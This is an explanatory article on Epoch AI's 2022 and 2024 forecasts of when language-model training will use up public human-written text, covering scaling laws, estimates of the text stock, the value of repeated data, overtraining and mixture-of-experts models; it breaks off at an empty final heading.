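# Epoch AI's forecasts of when AI training will run out of human-written text

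## What the forecast says, and the first version of 2022

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly on text that people wrote and put on the public web. They have trained each generation of models on far more text than the one before, while the supply of human writing grows slowly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a forecast in 2022 of when demand will catch up with supply, and replaced it with a revised forecast in June 2024.

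*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable supply of human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is the unit of text a language model processes. It is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about 0.8 of an English word. The paper forecasts that, if current trends continue, a single training run will use the whole supply sometime between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028.

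Epoch's researchers forecast when a training run will first use a dataset as large as the effective stock of public human-written text, a point called full use. The dataset is the distinct tokens a developer trains on, each counted once however often the run repeats it. The stock is all the public human-written text that exists at a given time, and the effective stock is that amount after removing the low-quality part and adding the gain from repeating the rest. People usually call this "running out" of text, which is slightly misleading because training doesn't consume text, and other models can train on the same web page. At full use, a developer can't enlarge the dataset with more public human text and has to find other data or continue with the data it has. Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to halt at that point, since models can keep growing for a while on a fixed dataset,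 and they think other kinds of data will probably take over.

### Why more compute calls for more text

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token of its training text well. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes, the training compute, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token:

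C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With a fixed budget, then, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more.

Until 2022, most developers favored larger models over more training data. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

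Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a poor use of the money. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. One of their three methods fitted the results with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

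E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because the data is finite. For a given compute budget C, the D that minimises L grows as C to the power α/(α+β). The two fitted exponents are nearly equal, so this power is close to one half, and the best dataset grows with about the square root of compute. (The three methods gave 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for this power; Kaplan's figure was 0.27.) With a hundred times the compute, the best model has about ten times the parameters and trains on about ten times the text.

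Because parameters and training tokens grow together, their ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the compute formula gives D ≈ √(C/0.3). For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, that is 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Gopher was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

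The Chinchilla rule has lasted, with some qualifications. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have also found that model and dataset should grow equally, but that fewer tokens per parameter are best when the text is of higher quality. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb, but treats it as a calibration from real training runs that the fitted coefficients don't cleanly produce.

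The rule meant that larger models would need much more training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. Later in 2022, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist concluded in a post called "chinchilla's wild implications" that high-quality training data would soon become the bottleneck. In the loss formula, adding parameters shrinks only A/N^α. Without more text, B/D^β stays the same, which limits how far the loss can fall.

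### The 2022 forecast

Epoch's researchers took up the question that autumn. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) credits nostalgebraist's post in its first sentence of background. To predict when the bottleneck would arrive, the researchers needed an estimate of how much text there was.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, split the supply in two. High-quality text was the kind that developers commonly trained on, roughly half of it filtered web pages and half books, scientific papers, code and news. The authors started with the parts that one can count:

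- Papers: up to 170 million, at about 6,000 words each, for 0.6 to 1 trillion words.
- Books: 10 to 30 million e-books at about 100,000 words each, averaged with an estimate from yearly publishing, for 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words.
- Code: the public repositories on GitHub, for 0.3 to 4.2 trillion "words", a wide range partly because nobody is sure what a word of code is.

They then assumed that these three make up 30% to 50% of all high-quality text, as they did in the datasets of the day, and scaled up. The midpoints of the ranges add up to 3 or 4 trillion words, which at a 40% share gives a total of 7.5 to 10 trillion. The paper's own estimate was a total of 9 trillion words (with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion), growing by 4% a year.

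The calculation includes web pages only as a multiple of the books, papers and code, so the answer would still have been 9 trillion words if the web had held ten times as much good writing. The forecast later failed because of this assumption.

Low-quality text was everything else that people type or record. Epoch AI estimated how much there is by combining several rough models, based on recorded speech, words per internet user, uploads to platforms such as YouTube and Twitter, the pages in search engines' indexes, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The results were very uncertain, and the estimate from indexed pages alone runs from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words.

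Epoch made two projections of demand. The first extended the past growth of training datasets. Epoch distrusted this projection because an abnormally fast rise in compute had driven that growth, so it also projected how much compute would be available and used the Chinchilla rule to calculate the matching dataset size. The table gives the median date at which each projection reaches each stock of data, in decimal years (2024.5 is the middle of 2024), with 90% intervals.

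| Stock | Past dataset growth continues | Datasets follow projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

The famous claim that high-quality text would be gone "before 2026" reflects the late end of these intervals, while the central estimate was 2024. The two projections for high-quality text are within months of each other because the stock of 9 trillion words was only about eight times what Chinchilla had trained on. For low-quality text, which would last much longer, the choice of projection moves the date by eight years.

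Villalobos and colleagues did not think these dates settled much. They called their assumptions "unrealistic" because the projections left out any major gain in data efficiency, and they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. That figure is informal and does not come from the stock calculation. They polled some members of the Epoch team and took the geometric mean of the answers, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever people disagree (for answers of 5% and 80%, the geometric mean is 20% and the ordinary average is 42.5%). The 2026 date was what followed if existing trends continued, in a model whose uncertainty they called very high, so anyone who quoted it as a prediction that AI would stall misread the forecast.

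### What happened in 2024

In April 2024 Meta released the first of its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts the training dataset at about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. The Llama 3 dataset comes to roughly 12 trillion words, or 11 trillion without the 8% that Meta classed as multilingual. Epoch AI's forecast was that datasets would reach 9 trillion words in the first half of 2024.

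The compute projection was just as accurate. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which followed in July, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much compute calls for about 11 trillion tokens, or 9 trillion words, though Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens. Overall, the 2022 paper forecast demand very well.

Datasets passed the predicted limit, and developers kept scaling. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that language-model datasets were doubling every eight months and training compute every five. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) repeated those figures in September 2026. The error was in the forecast's estimate of the text supply, and two findings from 2023 explain most of the error.

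One concerned the web. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, took pages from Common Crawl and removed nearly 90% of them, including pages in other languages, spam and duplicates. They also blocked Wikipedia and other well-known sources of good writing, to leave only ordinary web text. At equal compute, models trained on this text beat models trained on The Pile, a popular collection of which less than a fifth was web text. The models were small, with at most 7.5 billion parameters, but the result contradicted what most people in the field believed. It also left no reason to count web text only in proportion to books and papers. Penedo and colleagues got five trillion English tokens from Common Crawl, nearly as much as the whole web half of Epoch's 2022 estimate. In response, Villalobos and colleagues raised their figure for high-quality text about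 fivefold.

Later work is consistent with this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of each year's public dataset and each year's model design from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better designs improved it 3.7-fold. Some of the gain from data came from broader collection, but some came from better extraction and filtering, so the amount of "high-quality" text depends partly on how well people can process the rest.

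The other finding, from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), was that up to four passes through a dataset improve a model nearly as much as the same amount of new text. The 2022 estimate had in effect assumed a single pass, as most developers then used. Accounting for repetition raised Epoch's estimate of the effective stock by a further factor of two to five.

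Both teams cited the 2022 forecast as a reason for their research, so it helped prompt the work that overturned it. The forecast had already listed "learned metrics to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources" as one way the limit might move.

Epoch puts the old estimate at about 10 trillion tokens. Multiplying that by five, and then by two to five, gives 100 to 250 trillion. The 2024 figure of 300 trillion is somewhat higher because it comes from a new count. That is thirty times the old estimate, but Villalobos and colleagues found that datasets were growing about 2.4-fold a year, and at that pace they would grow thirtyfold in just under four years, which is about the gap between 2024 and 2028.

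The 2022 forecast's date of 2026 for high-quality text still appears in coverage written after the 2024 revision. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* reported the change correctly in June 2024, from a 2026 cutoff for high-quality text to a window of two to eight years for public text. But *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), from the Chinese technology column 爱范儿, gives 2026 to 2032 for all public text and then adds that the high-quality part may run out as early as 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *The Structural Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) gives 2026 to 2030 for high-quality text, which matches neither forecast. Of the three 2026 articles, *大模型竞争进入下半场* by 姚 (2026), a reporter for China's Science and Technology Daily, came closest by applying the range of 2026 to 2032 to high-quality public text. The 2024 estimate already excludes low-quality text, so that range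 is its forecast for high-quality text, and it gives no earlier date.

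## Estimating how much usable human text there is

For the 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues counted the web directly. They estimated how many pages search engines list, multiplied that by the text on an average page, and then adjusted the total for quality and repetition. Before the adjustments, the stock of text on the indexed web in year y is

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

where N is the number of pages, B the bytes of plain text per page, T the number of tokens per byte, and g the yearly growth rate.

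### Counting the pages

The number of pages is the hardest part to estimate. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a proxy for the indexed web and inferred its size from search results, a method that van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder published in 2016. If a word appears on one in a thousand pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, then Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. An estimate from a single word is noisy, so they used 100 "pivot words", spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from common to rare. They took the word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a filtered web dataset from Penedo and colleagues. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

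The average page in Common Crawl grew from about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021, and the paper uses 7,000. A token takes up about 4 bytes. So:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's own median is 510 trillion tokens, because it comes from a simulation that draws each input from a lopsided range. Bytes per token, for example, run from 2 to 5, and the lognormal distribution the paper uses for its inputs puts the median of that range near 3.2 rather than 4. Fewer bytes per token means more tokens. The range for the number of pages also stretches much further above 250 billion than below it. The final interval is so wide (130 to 2,100 trillion tokens) mainly because the page count varies twelvefold, while bytes per token vary 2.5-fold and page length varies by only a third.

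Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock of text grows by 0% to 10% a year, based on conflicting evidence. Google's index shows no clear growth over the past decade, although people keep publishing. One explanation is that old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive. Estimates of how many links break each year range from 2% to 16%, which would fit new pages arriving at around 10% a year. But the number of internet users grows by only 2% to 4% a year, and the average user doesn't seem to write more than before (tweets per user have stayed roughly constant). The assumed growth rate matters little, because growth of 20% instead of 10% would make the stock about 2.4 times as large after ten years, and training datasets have been growing by about that factor in a single year.

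The paper has two other counts to compare with this one.

| Stock | Basis | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Pages in the archive | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | Google result counts | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | Number of internet users | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Common Crawl has about 75 billion unique web addresses, which works out to 130 trillion tokens with the same page length and bytes per token. This is the most reliable of the three figures, since anyone can download the archive. It is also a lower bound on the amount of text in the indexed web.

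The third count is based on how much internet users write. Epoch AI used the user statistics of large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. It assumed that the average user had always written at the same rate, scaled the 2024 figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total is about ten times the 2024 figure. This total includes closed platforms such as Facebook, which search engines mostly can't reach, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web.

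### From all text to usable text

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate and repetition, so the next step is to decide how much of it a developer would want. Researchers have no accepted measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition in which one dataset is better than another of similar size if models trained on it perform better. In practice, measuring quality then means finding how much text a developer can discard before the model gets worse.

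Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10% to 40% of web text, after duplicates are removed, is usable without much loss of performance. Their main evidence is an experiment by Marion and colleagues (2023), who cut a sample of Common Crawl to 20% of its original size with the usual filters, then pruned it further by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The best results came from pruning half of the remaining text, which left 10% of the original. Villalobos and colleagues also drew on RefinedWeb, whose milder filters removed about 30% of the text, not counting other steps such as removing duplicates. At 20%, the middle of the estimated range on a logarithmic scale, 510 trillion tokens shrink to about 100 trillion.

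Actual datasets suggest that 20% may be generous. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, so it should hold nearly 60 trillion English tokens. RefinedWeb's five trillion are about 9% of that. RedPajama-Data-v2, a larger dataset from the same archive, has 30 trillion tokens, or 23% of the whole archive. Part of the difference is duplicate text. The range of 10% to 40% applies to text without duplicates, while the 510 trillion tokens probably still include many duplicate pages. If only 10% is usable, the final estimate halves to 150 trillion tokens, and at 40% it doubles to 600 trillion.

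The second adjustment is for repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated dataset is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. For small R, each repeat is worth nearly as much as new text. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original dataset, sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass on 178 billion.

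Villalobos and colleagues took the maximum gain from this research to be 3 to 15 times. They lowered the top of the range to 5, because 15 would take far more passes than the one to four that developers normally use. In the formula, a gain of 3 to 5 corresponds to between three and six passes. The full calculation is then

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

This calculation uses 3, the bottom of the range for repetition. A middle value of 4 would give 400 trillion tokens, still well inside the published interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

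### How much repetition is worth

The formula for repeated text doesn't account for the harm from overfitting, in which a model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. In the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula without most of the runs in which overfitting occurred.

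Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put overfitting back in. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, with up to 16 passes, and added a penalty to the Chinchilla loss formula. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P a fitted constant. A larger model therefore overfits sooner on the same text. They tested this by training the models that each formula recommended for a given budget. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model predicted unseen text better (a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3, where lower is better). In all three of their main comparisons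 the new formula chose between three and five passes, so the gain from repetition can't be much above 3 to 5 under ordinary settings. It is lower if the later passes are worth less than new text.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how much less repeated tokens are worth than new ones by comparing models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained only on new text. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as new ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

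These results can be converted into Epoch's factor. At the Chinchilla ratio, five passes are worth 1 + 4 × ½ = 3 times the dataset. At 300 tokens per parameter, ten passes are worth 1 + 9 × ½ = 5.5 times. These values are very close to Epoch's range of 3 to 5 and support using 3 for compute-optimal training.

All of these models are small by current standards. The largest in Chai and Xiong's experiments had 2 billion parameters, and nobody has published a test with close to 100 trillion distinct tokens. The result may also hold at larger scales, because when Chai and Xiong increased the amount of text in step with model size, the best number of passes through Common Crawl text stayed close to four, from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion. For code, the best number was about three.

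Better training methods could raise the factor. The most promising is stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a model's parameters toward zero and so makes memorising harder. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that the best weight decay was up to 30 times the usual value. They estimate that a model trained this way can learn as much as the standard method would from 2.3 times as much text. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models raised the estimate to 5.2 times. The standard method already repeated the text as many times as was useful, so these gains come on top of the gain from repetition. Both estimates are extrapolations to unlimited compute, and the best results from models they trained were 2.1 and 3.75 times.

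Two later papers found effects in the same direction. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts their overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training task, predicting the next token from copies of the text with random tokens hidden. From tests on models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they estimate that adding this task to strong weight decay has about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much text, for datasets of 200 to 400 million distinct tokens.

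If Kim and colleagues' gains held at full scale, the effective stock would be 600 to 1,500 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion. But those gains require a lot of compute. The researchers deliberately ignored how much compute their method uses, and some of their models were 140 times larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends for the amount of text. A developer who has only just reached full use won't have that much compute to spare. A factor of about 3 is therefore reasonable for estimating when text first runs short, and the higher values matter more for estimating how long a developer can keep going afterwards.

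### What else could move the total

Villalobos and colleagues expect the size of Google's index to match that of the indexed web to within a factor of 2 to 5. A factor of 5 alone would put the effective stock anywhere from 60 to 1,500 trillion tokens. Google's interface for programmers reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words, and the paper uses the higher counts. The lower counts would reduce the estimate to 150 trillion. The paper's references also include a 2024 article by Shepard that puts the index at 400 billion documents, which would raise the estimate to about 480 trillion. Google leaves out pages that it considers poor, but most of those would fail a developer's quality filter anyway.

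**Languages.** The estimate of 300 trillion tokens covers all languages, although the pivot words come from English text. If English makes up less of the web than its 45% share of Common Crawl, the whole web must be larger than estimated. One observatory of online languages estimates the English share at 20%, which would multiply the total by 2.25, to nearly 700 trillion tokens, but all of the extra text would be in other languages. At a 45% share, about 135 trillion tokens of the effective stock are in English. A developer using a mix like Llama 3's, with only 8% multilingual text, could therefore use less than half of the 300 trillion.

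**Blocked crawlers.** Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Crawlers can ignore the file, but those of the large developers have generally respected it, according to research cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind three training datasets and counted a token as restricted if its site fully blocked the crawler of at least one AI organisation. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the restricted share rose from almost nothing to over 5% of all tokens, and to over a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites, according to *terms.txt* (2026). Terms of service ruled out crawling or AI use for 45% of C4, one of the three datasets.

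Cutting the effective stock by 5% leaves 285 trillion tokens, and cutting it by 45% leaves 165 trillion. The 5% cut is closer to what developers have faced if they obey robots.txt but not terms of service, though it probably understates the loss of good text. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) notes that the same audit found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supply the most tokens, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. In May 2025, 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025).

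Blocking also doesn't remove copies that developers already have. *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, voluntarily removed the pages of blocked sites from every crawl back to 2013, but a developer who doesn't do this loses only new pages.

The forecast is about human-written text, but a growing share of the web is written or edited with AI. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl through an AI detector. In the sample from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI text was concentrated on commercial sites. In early 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages, compared with about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

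These shares are rough. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and it also counts human writing that someone has edited heavily with AI. According to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so the 35% may not hold for undated pages. However, a separate study by Dolezal and colleagues found the same share among newly published websites.

Removing every flagged page would lower the effective stock by a tenth, to 270 trillion tokens. It would lower growth by a larger proportion. If all web text grows by 5% a year and AI writes a third of the new text, human text grows by just over 3% a year, or 14% over four years instead of 22%.

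## Projecting how much text models will use, and when supply runs short

In 2024, Epoch updated its two earlier projections of demand for training text, one based on past dataset growth and the other on compute, and merged them into a single forecast.

### Two projections of demand

For the first projection, Villalobos and colleagues took about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 from Epoch's database and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time. The line rises by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten), which means that datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 0.48, or from 1.9-fold to 3-fold. The projection starts from 10 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the largest datasets when the paper came out in mid-2024:

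D = 10 trillion × 10^(0.38 × t)

where t is the number of years since then. Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion tokens, and starting from that figure would bring the forecast forward by about half a year.

The second projection starts from a 2022 forecast by Besiroglu and colleagues of the largest training budget in each future year, and uses the Chinchilla rule to turn compute into data:

D = √(20C/6)

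Datasets can therefore keep growing 2.4-fold a year only if compute grows nearly sixfold a year. Limits on chips, electricity and money will eventually prevent that. The two projections nearly coincide until about 2030, after which the compute-based one grows more slowly.

Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight by averaging their probabilities. If one projection puts the chance that datasets will still be below a certain size in a given year at 70% and the other puts it at 50%, the combined forecast is 60%. They kept the historical trend because it was simple, although they thought it conflicted with reasonable assumptions about compute.

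### When demand meets supply

The paper projects that the effective stock will grow from 300 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 400 trillion in 2028, when training datasets reach the same size. On the historical trend, datasets take log₁₀(40)/0.38 = 4.2 years to grow from 10 to 400 trillion tokens, which puts the date in 2028. The compute-based projection also gives 2028. Epoch expected the largest training run that year to take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and √(20 × 5 × 10²⁸/6) is about 400 trillion tokens. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because growth in compute drove the past growth in datasets, so both projections extend much the same history.

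Varying the stock of text and the growth rate shows where the published range of 2026 to 2032 comes from. The table gives the date, in decimal years, when models would use the full stock if the historical trend continued.

| Effective stock at full use | 1.9-fold growth a year | 2.4-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2028.2 | 2027.1 | 2026.6 |
| 400 trillion | 2030.4 | 2028.7 | 2027.8 |
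| 1,000 trillion | 2031.9 | 2029.8 | 2028.7 |

The corners match the published range, but each combines an extreme stock with an extreme growth rate, which is unlikely. If the two vary independently, the historical trend alone gives an 80% range of roughly 2027 to 2030. Most of the extra width in the published range probably comes from the compute-based projection, in which a slowdown in compute can delay full use of the stock by years.

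The date of full use isn't very sensitive to the size of the stock. Doubling the stock delays it by log₁₀(2)/0.38 = 0.8 years. If 40% of web text is usable rather than 10%, the effective stock is 600 trillion tokens instead of 150 trillion, but full use comes only about a year and a half later.

This comparison mixes two measures. The historical trend is measured in distinct tokens, while the effective stock of 300 trillion is about 100 trillion distinct tokens multiplied by three to account for repetition. No dataset of distinct usable text can grow past that 100 trillion, so the demand curve above that level must represent the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated dataset. If the trend continued, developers would reach 100 trillion distinct tokens in early 2027 and then depend on repetition until 2028.

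### Overtraining

The 2028 date assumes that developers choose the model that performs best for a given amount of training compute. Many prefer a smaller model, because generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so halving the parameters halves the cost of running it. They make up for part of the lost quality by training the smaller model on more text, which is called overtraining.

If a model trains on k times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the formula becomes D = √(20kC/6). Overtraining by a factor of five at the same compute takes about 2.2 (√5) times as much text and makes the model smaller by the same factor. Datasets growing 2.4-fold a year take about eleven months to grow that much, so the projected date of full use moves from 2028 to 2027, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and moves the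 date to 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues used a simple model of a developer's profit to judge how much overtraining to expect:

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h)

I is the number of tokens that customers buy, P is the price per token (in units of compute), and L is the reducible loss, the part of the loss that more parameters or more data can remove. I₀ sets the overall size of the market. A single fixed compute budget must cover both training (6ND) and running the model (2NI).

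The parameter r sets how strongly demand responds to quality. At r = 7, cutting the reducible loss by 10% roughly doubles demand. The parameter h sets how strongly demand responds to price. At h = 2, halving the price quadruples the tokens sold and doubles revenue, but at h = 1.1 the same cut raises revenue by only 7%. A high h therefore favors small, cheap models.

| r | h | Most profitable policy |
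|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | Close to the Chinchilla ratio |
| 7 | 2 | About 5x overtraining |
| 10 | 2.4 | Overtraining that rises with compute, about 100x at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The researchers chose these values because they seemed economically plausible, and didn't estimate them from sales. They set r to at least 7 because the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model falls roughly as C^(−0.15), and with a lower r a developer's profit wouldn't grow with training compute. Under the model, anything from no overtraining to a factor of 100 can be rational, and the researchers' preference for a factor of five is a judgement.

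Meta's Llama 3 models show that a high ratio of training tokens to parameters doesn't necessarily require a larger dataset. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which is about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio. The 8-billion-parameter model had about 1,900 tokens per parameter, close to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, trained on nearly the same number of tokens, at about twice the Chinchilla ratio. A developer can overtrain its smaller models on the dataset it assembled for its largest one, without any more text. The date when training uses all the available text therefore depends on how much developers overtrain their largest models, and 2025 was never a likely date.

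### Mixture-of-experts models

The Chinchilla rule comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small subnetworks (the experts) and send each token through only a few. Compute depends on the parameters active for each token, so C = 6ND still holds if N is the number of active parameters.

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, argued that sparse models will use up human text much sooner. He relied on experiments from January 2025 in which the compute-optimal number of tokens per active parameter was about three times that of a dense model when one parameter in eight was active, and about six times when one in 32 was. He also replaced Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter with 40, the ratio Meta measured for Llama 3. The sparser design then needs 6 × 40 = 240 tokens per active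 parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which he expected in 2026, needs 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs 1,400 trillion.

If models train on 240 tokens per parameter instead of the 20 in Epoch's forecast, they use √12, or about 3.5, times as much text at the same compute. They would then use all the available text about 1.4 years earlier than forecast, in 2027. If only one in eight parameters is active, they would do so one year earlier than forecast.

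A later study from Amazon supports Nesov's main point. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. At every compute budget, the best number of active parameters fell as the models became sparser, which left more compute for tokens. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP and experts a quarter as wide as the layer they replace, their fitted formula gives a model with a sparsity of one in eight nearly four times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one with a sparsity of one in 32 nearly eight times as many. These factors are somewhat larger than Nesov's, but the formula has to be extrapolated to cover dense models. It is better evidence for the ratio between sparse and dense models than for the total number of tokens in a frontier run, because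 its best dataset size grows with about the cube root of compute rather than the square root.

Hardware limits how sparse developers can make their models. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, sparser models were always better at a fixed number of FLOP. But very sparse models need more memory and communication between chips, so a real cluster does less useful computation. Once the researchers accounted for this, the sparsest model was no longer the best.

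Current models already use more text per active parameter than Nesov's ratio. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports training the larger model, with 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters active, on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) reports using 28.5 trillion tokens for a model with 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters active, or about 710 per active parameter. Some of this is probably ordinary overtraining to make the models cheaper to run, so these figures can't confirm the factor of six, but they show that the old ratio of 20 is a poor guide to what developers do.

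Sparse models do not need more text to reach a given quality. In the experiments Nesov used, a sparse model matched a dense model's loss with a third to a sixth of the compute and about the same number of tokens. Mixture-of-experts designs therefore bring forward the date when training uses all the available text, without lowering the quality a developer can reach by then.

### Undertraining after full use

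Once a developer has used all the text, it can still make the model larger and train it with fewer tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which is called undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculated how much undertraining would help with the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens. The benefit levels off at the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, and reaching that point takes two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They estimate that undertraining could sustain progress for three to six more years, at a falling rate.

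The ceiling follows from the loss formula. Because the exponents α and β are about equal, the loss from finite parameters and the loss from finite data are also about equal in a compute-optimal model. Making the model ever larger on the same data removes only the parameter loss, which cuts the reducible loss by about half. If the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.15), halving it by compute-optimal scaling would take 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much compute.

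The true gain may be smaller, because the 300 trillion tokens already include several passes through the text, and larger models overfit sooner on repeated text.

The gain from undertraining may also vary across tasks. Nakamura et al. (2026), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that tasks that rely on memorised knowledge improve with more parameters, but reasoning is best at a certain ratio of tokens to total parameters. Enlarging a model without adding training text lowers that ratio, so undertraining may improve a model's knowledge more than its reasoning.

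### Dataset sizes since 2024

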